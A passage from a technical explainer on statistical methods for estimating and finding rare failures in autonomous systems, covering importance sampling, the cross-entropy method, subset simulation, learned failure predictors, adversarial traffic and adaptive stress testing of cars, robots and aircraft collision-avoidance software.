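Dietrich and colleagues tried their method on a simulated car braking behind another. They started with a set of speeds and distances from which a car braking at 8 metres per second squared should always stop in time, then simulated a car that could brake at only 3. The failures formed a thin strip along the edge of the set and made up 0.845% of it. The researchers used a surrogate model, a fast approximation fitted to earlier runs, to estimate roughly where the strip was, and ran extra tests there.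 The gap between their bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. With simple Monte Carlo it shrank in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it took four times as many tests instead of twice as many.

Importance sampling helped much less with a simulated quadrotor drone. The drone's failure rate was about 1.37%, and a million tests gave an upper bound of 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% with simple Monte Carlo. The learned region missed some of the failures, so the researchers sent only 15% of the tests there. Failures were also common enough for simple Monte Carlo to do well with a million tests.

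### Weights in long simulations

A driving simulation involves many random choices, since every other road user can do something different at each moment. The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights at every step, so small variations at each step can compound into very large differences between runs. Suppose the weight at each step has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.05, and the steps are independent. The mean square of the product is then 1.05 to the power of the number of steps. That is about 1.3 after 5 steps but about 17,000 after 200, when a few runs would dominate the estimate.

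The remedy is to alter as few steps as possible. Liu and colleagues propose a simulated-traffic test that does this when estimating crash rates. At each moment, the simulator calculates how much danger each surrounding vehicle poses. For each manoeuvre the vehicle could make, it multiplies the probability that a human driver would make that manoeuvre by the estimated probability that the manoeuvre would lead to a crash. The simulator makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely only for the most dangerous vehicle and leaves the others to drive naturally. If no vehicle poses a danger, it changes nothing, so the weight for that step is exactly 1.

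The crash probabilities come from a model of human driving, used in place of the car under test. If the car has weaknesses that human drivers don't, the simulator won't oversample the situations that expose them. The estimate will remain unbiased, but the test will lose its speed advantage for these failures, because they will turn up only about as often as in ordinary traffic.

### The cross-entropy method

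So far the tester has needed some idea of where the failures are. The cross-entropy method finds a proposal automatically, by moving it towards danger in stages. It needs a graded score and a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as bell curves with a movable centre. It works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of tests, starting with the original distribution, and run them.
2. Rank the runs by score and keep the most dangerous 10%, say. Their mildest score becomes a temporary failure threshold. If that score is already beyond the real failure limit, use the real limit.
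3. Weight the selected runs by *q(x)/r(x)* and fit a new proposal to them. The best fit is the one with the smallest cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly one distribution represents another.
4. Draw the next batch from the new proposal and repeat until the threshold reaches the real limit.
5. Draw a final batch from the last proposal and calculate the weighted failure rate.

For example, suppose a car crashes whenever the error in a sensor reading is more than four standard deviations too high. With normally distributed errors, this happens about once in 32,000 runs. The proposal is a bell curve with a fixed width and a movable centre, and the gap to the pedestrian shrinks steadily as the error grows. With large batches, the method would proceed like this:

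| Round | Centre of the proposal | Threshold for the selected runs | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 (the real limit) | 4.23 |

After three rounds, about 59% of the draws are failures. Another 450 tests would then measure the failure rate to within 10%, while simple Monte Carlo would need about 3.2 million. Even with 1,000 runs in each round, the total would be under 3,500.

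The example is easy because the failures are all on one side. If readings that were far too low also caused crashes, a single bell curve could not cover both ends without wasting most of its draws in the middle. Delecki and colleagues found a similar problem with a simulated pendulum that a controller has to keep upright. Random pushes made it fall about twice in 100,000 runs, either to the left or to the right. Their version of the cross-entropy method learned to push in only one direction, and over ten trials of 50,000 simulations each, its estimates averaged 54% below the true rate. Those estimates varied much less than simple Monte Carlo's, with a spread of 5 percentage points compared with 99.

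Repeating the method and checking that the answers agree is therefore not a reliable safeguard. Delecki and colleagues instead trained a neural network to set the distribution of each push based on the pendulum's current position and speed. This proposal covered falls in both directions, and its estimates averaged only 4% below the true rate.

Other researchers have changed the shape of the proposal. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, use a neural network that maps a complicated distribution of outcomes onto a simple bell curve. They search for failures in the simpler space, where separate types are easier to cover, and then map the results back. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, build on a version of the method that replaces the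 hard cut-off in step 2 with a smooth curve, so every run helps to fit the next proposal. They start with a mixture of about 20 distributions and remove redundant ones along the way. They also add a component that often draws extreme settings, and gradually reduce its share as the proposal improves. On their test problems, their method was faster and more accurate than the version they built on.

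O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a complete self-driving system in 2018. Their proposal covered about 500 parameters, including the starting positions and speeds of five other cars and 404 numbers in the neural network that drove them. The method shifted sampling toward scenarios in which the other cars boxed in the self-driving car and those behind it drove 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as simple Monte Carlo. This gain is small compared with the one in the sensor example, probably in part because the researchers limited how far the proposal could move, to keep the weights stable and the other drivers realistic.

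Learning a proposal also takes simulations. In one experiment, O'Kelly and colleagues used 100 rounds of 5,000 runs to learn the proposal, then 100,000 runs to estimate the rate of an event that occurred about 12 times in a million. The standard error was 8.9 in a million, whereas simple Monte Carlo with all 600,000 runs would have given about 4.5 in a million. Importance sampling gave a better estimate per run only if the learning runs are not counted. Learning a proposal makes more sense for rarer events, or for a team that also wants a large collection of dangerous runs to study.

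### Subset simulation

Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a series of more common events. A car can't hit a pedestrian without first coming within 1 metre, and it can't come within 1 metre without first coming within 2. The probability of a collision is therefore the probability of coming within 2 metres, multiplied by the probability of coming within 1 metre in those cases, and so on down to contact. If there are six such steps and each has a probability of 0.1, then

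$$p=0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1=10^{-6}$$

The tester doesn't have to choose the distances in advance. With batches of 1,000, the method works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 settings from the original distribution, run them and keep the 100 with the most dangerous scores. The mildest of these scores is the first threshold, which about 10% of runs reach.
2. Make a small random change to the settings of one of the 100 runs. Decide whether to accept the change according to how common the new settings are in real use compared with the old ones. Then run the test, and go back to the old settings if the new score falls short of the threshold.
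3. Repeat step 2, starting from all 100 runs, until there are 1,000 runs that have all reached the threshold. This procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores a distribution through a chain of small random moves.
4. Keep the most dangerous 100 of these runs, set a new threshold and continue until the threshold reaches the real failure limit.
5. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

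The tests in step 3 follow the original distribution, restricted to runs at least as dangerous as the threshold. The tests need no weights because the thresholds direct them toward failures.

Six batches of 1,000 make about 6,000 runs. If the runs within each batch were independent, the relative error would be about 23%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 32,000 runs in total, compared with 100 million for simple Monte Carlo. In practice the runs in a chain resemble one another, so subset simulation needs more than 32,000, but it can still need far fewer than simple Monte Carlo.

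The benefit of staged methods depends on how rare the failure is. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) compared simple Monte Carlo with several of these methods, including multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation. On a simple mathematical problem, simple Monte Carlo was more efficient for events more common than about 1 in 1,000, because the staged methods use runs on their intermediate steps. For an event with a probability of 3.6 in a million, splitting had a mean squared error about 70 times smaller than simple Monte Carlo's.

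Splitting did worse than simple Monte Carlo on another problem, where a controller has to drive a small car up a hill. Other researchers had formally proved that the controller works whenever the car starts from rest. Sinha and his co-authors gave the car a tiny random starting speed, and the controller failed about 16 times in a million. The failing settings formed a thin, irregular shape that was hard to explore with small random moves. Splitting's mean squared error was more than twice that of simple Monte Carlo. The team's own method, which also uses the slope of the score and reshapes the space with a neural network, had less than half the error of simple Monte Carlo.

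Some developers already use subset simulation and similar methods in their scenario-based testing, according to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing self-driving systems that drew on discussions with practitioners. The developers named the large number of parameters in realistic scenarios as a key limitation.

### Why the staged methods need a graded score

Both the cross-entropy method and subset simulation start by picking the most dangerous 10% of the first batch. If the failure rate is one in a million and each test only passes or fails, all 1,000 runs in that batch will almost certainly pass, and the tester can't rank them or set an intermediate threshold. Drawing until a failure turned up would take a million runs on average, which is what these methods are meant to avoid. The tester can instead learn a proposal from weaker versions of the system, which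 fail more often.

A graded score also has to worsen as conditions approach a failure. Suppose a car has two faults. One makes it brake a little late, so the gap shrinks gradually as conditions get worse. The other makes its camera software lose sight of a pedestrian, but only at one angle of the sun. At nearby angles the car stops with plenty of room. The worst 10% of the first batch will consist mostly of late braking, and each later stage will concentrate on it further. The method could then measure the late braking accurately and miss the camera fault. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling for systems that can fail in several separate ways. But no choice of proposal can make up for a score that doesn't worsen as conditions approach one of the faults.

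### Waymo's logged drives

Waymo researchers have combined importance sampling with a surrogate model so that the same tests can both find failures and measure how common they are. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, Conference on Robot Learning, 2024) presents the method. The researchers used 44,911 segments of logged driving, each with 32 simulated versions of what could happen next with the driving software in control of the car.

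A segment's score was the 25th percentile of time-to-collision across the 32 versions, so that a few odd simulations would not decide the result. The researchers counted a segment as a failure if its score was 0.43 seconds or less, a limit they chose so that exactly 1% of segments, about 449, would fail.

They first summarised each driving scene in 12 numbers. After scoring a small random batch, they fitted a Gaussian process, a surrogate model that predicts the score of every other segment, with an uncertainty for each prediction. They then chose two more batches whose results would do most to show which segments fail. They could score a segment from only 5 of its 32 versions, which took 5/32 of the computing time. This is the "multifidelity" part of the method. The three batches together took as much computing time as 50 full evaluations, far less than the proposal in the 2018 highway study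 required.

The final estimate used about 2,250 segments, drawn mostly from those the surrogate predicted were likely to fail, and weighted the results to correct for this uneven sampling. Errors in the surrogate's predictions therefore don't bias the estimate, as long as every failing segment has some chance of being drawn.

| Method | Share of failures found | Relative variance of the estimated rate |
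|---|---|---|
| Waymo's method | 51% | 0.0085 |
| Simple Monte Carlo baseline | 4.8% | 0.135 |
| Importance sampling baseline | 5.1% | 0.054 |
| Cross-entropy method | 9.6% | 0.044 |

The method found ten times as many failures as the simple Monte Carlo and importance sampling baselines. Its variance was about 15 times smaller than that of simple Monte Carlo and about 6 times smaller than that of importance sampling. The importance sampling baseline favoured segments that a separate model, trained on earlier versions of the driving software, had rated as difficult, but it found only slightly more failures than random draws.

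The 15-fold figure probably overstates the advantage over simple Monte Carlo. The researchers' baseline gave each segment a random score and drew segments according to those scores, which adds noise. If all segments had an equal chance of being drawn, 2,250 draws at a 1% failure rate would give a relative variance of about 0.044. Waymo's method would still have about a fifth of that variance. The tenfold gain in failures found is not affected, since 2,250 random draws would cover about 5% of the segments either way.

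The cross-entropy method again concentrated on some of the failures and missed others. It did find dangerous segments, as the average time-to-collision of those it chose fell from 6.55 seconds in the first batch to 2.2 in the third. But the final draws based on its proposal included fewer than a tenth of the failures.

The Waymo results also show that keeping the rate unbiased meant finding fewer failures. If the researchers had taken only the 2,250 segments that the surrogate ranked as most likely to fail, they would have found about 80% of the failures instead of 51%. But they could not have calculated an unbiased rate from those segments, because the lower-ranked ones would have had no chance of selection.

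A failure rate of 1% is high by the standards of road safety, and simple Monte Carlo needs only about 10,000 tests to measure it to within 10%. The study doesn't show how well the surrogate would work for failures that occur once in a million segments, where the first batches would contain few runs that came near the limit. The method also needs a numerical score, which the researchers list as a limitation.

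### Finding crashes without measuring their rate

Aimed tests give a failure rate only if someone calculates the weights. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. They simulated another vehicle cutting in front of the truck and added random errors to that vehicle's position as the truck perceived it. In 2,000 runs with errors drawn from their noise model, the truck never crashed.

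They then trained a generative model on the most dangerous runs, in stages much like those of the cross-entropy method. After 1,000 training runs, the model produced nine collisions in 300 tests. The researchers judged that in four of them the truck could not have braked in time, and they attributed the other five to the planner.

To convert the 3% hit rate into a crash rate, the researchers would need to know how much more likely each sequence of errors was under the generative model than under the noise model. They don't report a crash rate, and the 2,000 clean runs show only that it is probably below 0.15% under the noise model. That figure doesn't describe a real truck, because the researchers set the noise at the largest errors a sensor would be allowed to make.

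## What can be done when each test only passes or fails?

When tests only pass or fail, testers can learn which situations are likely to cause failures from a system that fails more often, such as an earlier version of the one they are testing, or from a model of the dangers the tested system will face. In experiments with simulated robots and cars, these approaches have cut the number of tests needed by factors ranging from 14 to several thousand. They help little with kinds of failure that are absent from both the earlier version and the model.

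A guide that steers tests toward failures has to learn from examples of failures, but the tester needs the guide to find them. The cross-entropy method gets around this only if each run returns a graded score. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) extended the method to long simulations, using a neural network that chooses a disturbance at every step, but their version also needs a graded score.

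For the simulated humanoid that falls once in 110,000 runs, collecting 100 falls to train a guide would take about 11 million runs. That is nearly 40 times as many as it took to train the humanoid.

### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, proposed a way around this in 2018. It is early work on small agents, programs that had learned by trial and error to steer a racing car or keep a humanoid on its feet. Such agents fail often while they are still learning, and the training software can record those failures at no extra cost. The method uses these records as follows:

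1. For each training run, record the starting conditions, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the software added to the agent's actions, and whether the run ended in failure.
2. Discard the earliest runs, in which the agent failed very frequently.
3. Train a neural network on the rest to estimate the probability of failure from the other recorded details. This network is the failure predictor.
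4. Use the predictor to choose tests for the finished agent.

In the driving experiments, the starting conditions were 12 numbers describing the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. In the humanoid experiments, the starting condition was a standing pose, and a run failed if the humanoid's head dropped below 0.7 metres.

The researchers use a simplified case to explain why failures of weak agents can help. Suppose the probability of failure is the product of two parts:

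$$f(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

Here *g* is how dangerous the starting conditions *x* are for any agent, and *h* is how prone the agent θ is to failing. If an earlier agent fails 100 times as often as the finished one, it provides 100 times as many examples for learning *g*. The predictor may still get *h* badly wrong for the finished agent, but this doesn't matter, because the error multiplies every prediction by the same number and leaves their ranking unchanged.

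### Searching for a failure

To search for a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, and ran only the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. They repeated this with new draws until the agent failed. The new draws add some variety, since the predictor might be wrong about the single setting it rates worst. If the predictor were perfect, always testing that setting would be fastest.

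They tried this on five agents of each kind. In driving, the median number of tests to the first failure was 5, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it was 33, compared with 110,000. Choosing from ten times as many candidates reduced these medians further, to 3 and 11.

The time savings were smaller because the predictor needed training. Finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours on average with random tests. With the predictor, it took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, which is about 61 times faster overall.

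A simpler approach is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 tests to find a failure, but one of the five agents passed every rerun and could still fail from other starting conditions. The predictor can do better because it also rates poses that no agent has tried.

### Measuring the failure rate

The researchers also used the predictor for importance sampling. They drew settings in proportion to how common they are and to the square root of their predicted probability of failure:

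$$r(x)\propto q(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

The square root applies when a system can pass one run and fail the next with identical settings. Suppose the humanoid always falls from pose A and falls 1% of the time from pose B, and the two poses are equally common. Pose A contributes 100 times as much to the failure rate, but the best plan tests it only 10 times as often. A few runs are enough to show that pose A always ends in a fall, while measuring pose B's failure rate takes many.

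The tester draws a setting from the original distribution and runs it with probability √*f(x)*, where *f(x)* is the predicted probability of failure. Otherwise, the tester discards it and draws again. If a drawn setting has a predicted failure probability of 1 in 10,000, it has a 1% chance of being run. Weighting the failures keeps the estimate unbiased, as long as *f(x)* is above zero for every setting where the agent can fail.

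In driving, getting within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time took 750 tests with the predictor and 11,000 with simple Monte Carlo. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 and 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold gains are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a rate estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

Uesato and colleagues argue that the predictor must have covered all the failures, because if it had badly undersampled any kind of failure, the estimates would have varied widely. This is convincing for their two systems, because they had measured the true failure rates with 5 million random runs in driving and 20 million for the humanoid. A tester without such measurements might see only similar estimates that are all too low.

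The researchers also used the predictor to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent, taken from different points in training. Simple Monte Carlo could not rank 36 of them because they never failed in its tests. The evaluation used 500,000 runs, which is 10,000 per version if they were split equally. A version that fails once in 30,000 runs would pass all 10,000 about 72% of the time. The predictor let the researchers pick a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have picked with simple Monte Carlo. Reliability didn't rise steadily during training, so the latest version would have been a poor choice.

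### When the finished system fails differently

The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like those of the earlier, weaker agents.

Guided testing can do worse than random testing. Suppose the finished humanoid has a new fault that makes it fall once in 200,000 runs, from poses that earlier versions handled well. If the square root of the predicted probability for those poses is a hundredth of its average, guided testing will select them a hundred times less often than random testing would. The fault will appear only once in 20 million tests.

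The humanoid predictor has a partial safeguard. It compares each pose with the 32 most similar ones on record and tends to give a higher probability of failure if none of them is close. Unfamiliar poses therefore get more tests, but this doesn't help if the new fault affects familiar poses.

Another safeguard is to run random and guided tests in parallel, with half the runs for each. If the random half produces several failures, the tester uses the random estimate; otherwise, the tester uses the guided one. This takes at most twice as many runs as random testing alone, but the guided estimate can still be wrong. With 15,000 random runs, there is a 93% chance of missing the new humanoid fault, and the tester would then probably rely on an estimate that leaves it out.

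The same problem arises if the guide comes from a different system. Yang and colleagues tested a simulated car in overtaking manoeuvres, using a guide based on a more cautious driver model. The estimated crash rate never converged to the true one, probably because the guide left out situations that were dangerous only for the less cautious car. Averaging three guides, based on normal, aggressive and cautious driving, solved the problem for all three cars in the study and needed 27 to 36 times fewer tests than ordinary simulated traffic. Adjusting the mix to each car increased the reduction to 43 to 46 times. The method still requires every situation that is dangerous for the car to be dangerous for at least one of the driver models.

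A later method corrects the predictor during testing. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025), Yang, Xu and colleagues first trained a pass/fail predictor on a different version of the agent, or on agents with different algorithms. They then retrained it after every 5,000 tests of the agent being evaluated. They chose a fixed share of the tests at random and drew the rest from settings where the predicted probability of failure was at least 50%.

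The share of tests drawn at random mattered. For one agent, a two-legged walker, the predictor initially flagged 41% of failures. After 150,000 tests with no random draws, it flagged only 4%, because it had kept retraining on the failures it already detected. With 20% random draws it flagged 27%, and with 50% it flagged 45%.

Even so, if a fifth of the tests are random, finding a failure that the predictor misses takes five times as many tests as it would with random testing alone. The researchers also note that a poor initial predictor can slow the whole process.

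Some evidence suggests that related language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are individually accurate. But the study measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A tester would instead need to know whether the questions a weak model gets wrong include the few that a strong model gets wrong.

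Stronger models' failures may also be harder to predict. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how well the early steps of an attempt predict whether it will fail, compared with other attempts at the same task. Across 17 models, the predictions tended to be worse for more capable models. For one strong model in another dataset, they were practically no better than chance. These results are about which attempt at a task will fail, so a predictor might still identify the tasks where failures are most common.

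### Teaching traffic when to be dangerous

Self-driving researchers have another source of information, because they can often tell which moments in traffic are dangerous before anyone crashes. Feng, Sun and colleagues used this information to train the vehicles around the car under test (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). As in the simulated-traffic test by Liu and colleagues, only the most threatening vehicle departs from natural driving, and only at critical moments. In their test, a neural network learns how often that vehicle should attempt a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, at those moments.

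The training signal depends only on whether the car crashes. Let *C* be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, *w*<sub>r</sub> the importance weight under the traffic the network is learning to produce, and *w*<sub>b</sub> the weight under the traffic that supplies the training runs. The reward is

$$\text{reward}=-C\,w_r\,w_b$$

Runs without a crash receive a reward of zero. A crash receives a smaller penalty if the new traffic makes it more likely, because its weight is then smaller. The average of *C w*<sub>r</sub>*w*<sub>b</sub> over the training runs equals the mean square of the weighted crash results, so a higher reward means a lower variance for the estimated crash rate.

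This reward can fail if the network generates its own training runs. Only crashes are penalised, so the network can improve its score by avoiding crashes that are hard to measure. In the researchers' experiment, this led to a crash rate that was too low. They therefore kept the training traffic fixed, with a 1% chance of the dangerous manoeuvre at critical moments.

They also applied the filtering that Liu and Feng analysed, removing uneventful moments from the training data and joining up the rest. In theory, a moment is uneventful if nothing the surrounding vehicles do would change the chance of a crash, but in practice the researchers used a model to estimate the risk over the next second or so. "Dense" describes this edited data and doesn't mean that each run returns a graded score, although the risk estimate used for editing is a graded measure of danger. A tester with only pass/fail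 results and no such model could not edit the data this way.

In a simpler experiment, a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. The editing removed 80.5% of the runs completely, and 99.3% of all time steps. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical network trained on all the data made no progress.

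For the main method, they counted the tests needed to measure the crash rate with a margin of error of 30%:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
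| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the two-lane simulation, crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic as in ordinary traffic, but testing was only 2,100 times faster. Because the weights varied, the estimate needed about 290 crashes, compared with about 30 in ordinary traffic. These figures don't include the training, which ran on 500 processor cores. But using the same trained traffic to test a second driving model was also about 1,000 times faster than using ordinary traffic, with no retraining.

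On the test tracks, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among virtual vehicles. The speed-ups were far larger there, partly because the researchers used simpler models of human drivers. They expected the full models to require around 10,000 laps, too many for a university team. The simulated results are therefore a better guide to what the method can do in realistic traffic. The car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so these tests could not reveal faults in how it detects other vehicles.

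### Dangers missing from the data

Feng and colleagues' method can miss a weakness that only the car under test has. At a critical moment, the network can give the dangerous manoeuvre a probability of up to 99.9%, leaving as little as 0.1% for all the others. If a fault makes the car crash after one of those other manoeuvres, the trained traffic could reveal it up to a thousand times less often than ordinary traffic.

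The method can also miss dangers missing from its model of traffic. For example, the study covered moving vehicles and road layout but not weather. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) argues that driver models probably miss very risky behaviour too, because recordings contain so little of it. The paper fits a simple curve to how often risky behaviour occurs, which brings simulated crash rates closer to real ones.

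Liu and colleagues use studies of what causes crashes to correct their simulated traffic. They work out how much each type of human error contributes to each type of crash, assuming that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes it causes. This can correct the frequency of known types of crash, but it can't add a type that the studies don't include.

Simulators can still produce surprises by combining known hazards. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) combined the *Nature* method with a list of hazards, each with rules for when it can occur and how likely it is. In one simulation, a vehicle cut in front of a car running Autoware. The car braked to a stop, then pulled away so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it. No one had scripted this sequence, although the cut-in and the inattentive driver behind both came from the list.

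Sun and colleagues also estimated a crash rate for Autoware's planning software, using about 6,000 runs in which it received perfect information about its surroundings. The rate was about 4 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate they give for human drivers. Failures this common are much easier to find than those of a well-tested car. The simulator also can't produce hazards that aren't on the list, so if the list omits objects falling off lorries, more runs won't show how the car reacts to them.

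## What does a search for the worst case find, and what does it miss?

A search for the worst case uses earlier results to steer new tests towards failure, so it can find crashes that random testing might take years to produce. It doesn't measure how often those crashes would happen in real use. Without further guidance, it also tends to find the same failure repeatedly, and some of the crashes it finds are so unlikely, or so hard to avoid, that engineers can learn little from them.

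### Turning a safety rule into a number

Falsification, the search for any failure at all, starts with a safety rule. The tester converts the rule into a score, called the robustness, which is positive if a run keeps the rule and negative if the run breaks it. For the rule "the car must stay at least half a metre from the pedestrian", the score is

$$\rho=\min_t\,(g(t)-0.5)$$

where *g(t)* is the gap in metres at time *t*. The formula takes the minimum because a single moment is enough to break the rule.

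A rule can also have several parts. Two aircraft have a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Enough distance in either direction keeps them safe, so the score takes the larger of the two margins at each moment:

$$\rho=\min_t\,\max\big(h(t)-500,\;v(t)-100\big)$$

In their survey, Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate such a score. If two aircraft are 10,000 feet apart at the same altitude, a small change in altitude does not change the margin at that moment. Rescaling the variables can help, but the tester needs to know their ranges.

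An optimiser then looks for the settings with the lowest score. Simulated annealing, for example, makes random changes to a single test and sometimes accepts a higher score so that it doesn't get stuck in a local minimum. An evolutionary search combines and alters the most dangerous tests in a population.

To see one round of evolutionary search, suppose the pedestrian in the braking example freezes in the car's lane, so that timing no longer matters. The brakes take half a second to come on. The stopping distance is then the distance covered in that half-second plus *v*²/(19.6*μ*), where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *μ* is the friction. This calculation replaces the simple box of failing settings used earlier. The search might begin with these four tests:

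| Test | Speed | Distance to pedestrian | Friction | Stopping distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 km/h | 35 m | 0.5 | 31.5 m | 3.0 |
| B | 30 km/h | 30 m | 0.2 | 21.9 m | 7.6 |
| C | 45 km/h | 50 m | 0.7 | 17.6 m | 31.9 |
| D | 20 km/h | 45 m | 0.8 | 4.7 m | 39.8 |

The search keeps A and B, which have the lowest scores, and makes new tests from them. A mutation of A lowers the friction from 0.5 to 0.45, and the car stops 0.9 metres short of the pedestrian, for a score of 0.4. A combination takes its speed and distance from A and its friction from B. The car needs 67 metres to stop but has only 35, so it hits the pedestrian, and the test scores −0.5. Falsification can end there, although a real search would usually need more tests and rounds.

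An engineer would learn little from this crash, because the car would need about 60 metres to stop even if the brakes came on instantly. At this speed and distance, the half-second delay causes the crash only if the friction is between about 0.34 and 0.44. On a more slippery road, the car would break the rule no matter how good its brakes were, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

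### Finding a likely route to failure

Testers can make the search favour realistic failures by including in the objective how likely the settings are in real use. The simplest way is to minimise ρ − λ*q(x)*, where *q(x)* is the probability of the settings and λ controls its weight.

Adaptive stress testing applies this idea to long simulations. It trains an adversary by reinforcement learning to choose a disturbance at every step, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the adversary this reward:

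$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log q(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

*R*<sub>E</sub> is a fixed bonus, and *d* is the miss distance, or how close the run came to failing. The last line is the log of how likely disturbance *x*<sub>t</sub> is when the simulation is in state *s*<sub>t</sub>. These logs add up to the log of the likelihood of the whole sequence. Three disturbances that each have a 1 in 10 chance lower the adversary's score by 6.9 points, while a single 1 in 100 disturbance lowers it by 4.6, so the adversary scores higher with the single one if both lead to a crash.

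Every failure earns the same bonus, so the adversary gains nothing by making a crash more severe. Once it can cause a crash, it can increase its reward only by finding a more likely way to cause one. If no miss distance is available, the tester can use a large fixed penalty instead, but the search may then take much longer.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used the method on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system and supplied prototypes as compiled software, so the researchers couldn't see its internal state. Their adversary therefore chose only the seed for the simulator's random number generator at each step. By replaying the same seeds, it could return to any promising point in a simulation and try different seeds from there.

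The researchers took 100 starting positions for two aircraft from a statistical model of American air traffic. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew, except that they always obeyed the system's climb and descent instructions after a delay of three to five seconds. With 2,000 simulations per starting position, the search found a near-collision from 18 of the 100 positions. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations per starting position, it found a near-collision from 25 of 100. In a separate comparison with two aircraft, simple Monte Carlo found none in the same computing time.

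Some results pointed to real weaknesses. In one case with three aircraft, the system gave all the pilots the same instruction to climb, so the aircraft drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, which can produce conflicting messages when there are three. The developers already knew about this rare problem and were working on it.

Other near-collisions required very strange flying. In some, the pilot steered hard against the instruction before obeying it. In others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly swerved up or down towards another just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues believe such swerves are even rarer than the search's likelihood term implied, because the model behind it left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful.

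The researchers also searched for cases where ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. They ran both systems side by side and rewarded the adversary for causing a near-collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. They kept the ten highest-scoring runs from each of 2,700 starting positions, or 27,000 in total. Of these, 28 ended in a near-collision only with ACAS X. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 that did so only with TCAS. ACAS X was therefore safer by this count, but it had weaknesses that a comparison of overall failure rates would have hidden. For example, it tended to warn pilots later, which reduced unnecessary alerts but sometimes left too little time when an aircraft was climbing or descending fast.

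### Why the search gives no failure rate

The search's 18% result is the share of starting positions from which an adversary could bring about a near-collision, however unlikely the manoeuvres, so it does not estimate how often ACAS X fails. In nearly 6 million simulated encounters based on the same traffic model, a later version had a near-collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000, a rate about a thousand times lower.

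The likelihoods of individual runs don't give a failure rate either. Lee and colleagues report a value of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one near-collision, but this is a probability density, useful only for comparing one sequence of manoeuvres with another. Any exact sequence is very improbable, even one from an ordinary flight.

An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret. For the 82 starting positions where the search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues can't tell whether one was impossible or the search missed it. But when a random test finds no failures, the rule of three at least gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

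Testers can instead measure how thoroughly they have covered the possible disturbances. One measure, called dispersion, is the radius of the largest test-free ball in the space of disturbances. Dispersion, like a grid of tests, works best with few dimensions. With 400 disturbances, even two values for each give more than 10¹²⁰ combinations.

### Mutating earlier tests

Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, makes small changes to existing tests and keeps the useful ones as starting points for further changes. It overlaps with evolutionary search, but a fuzzer normally continues after the first failure. It may also keep a test that passed if the system did something new.

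For example, a fuzzer could take the braking test with a friction of 0.45, where the car stopped 0.9 metres short, and lower the friction to 0.42. The car then needs 36 metres to stop but has only 35, so it hits the pedestrian. The fuzzer records the crash and can mutate this test again. This failure is more useful than the crash on ice, because the car would have stopped in 28 metres without the half-second delay.

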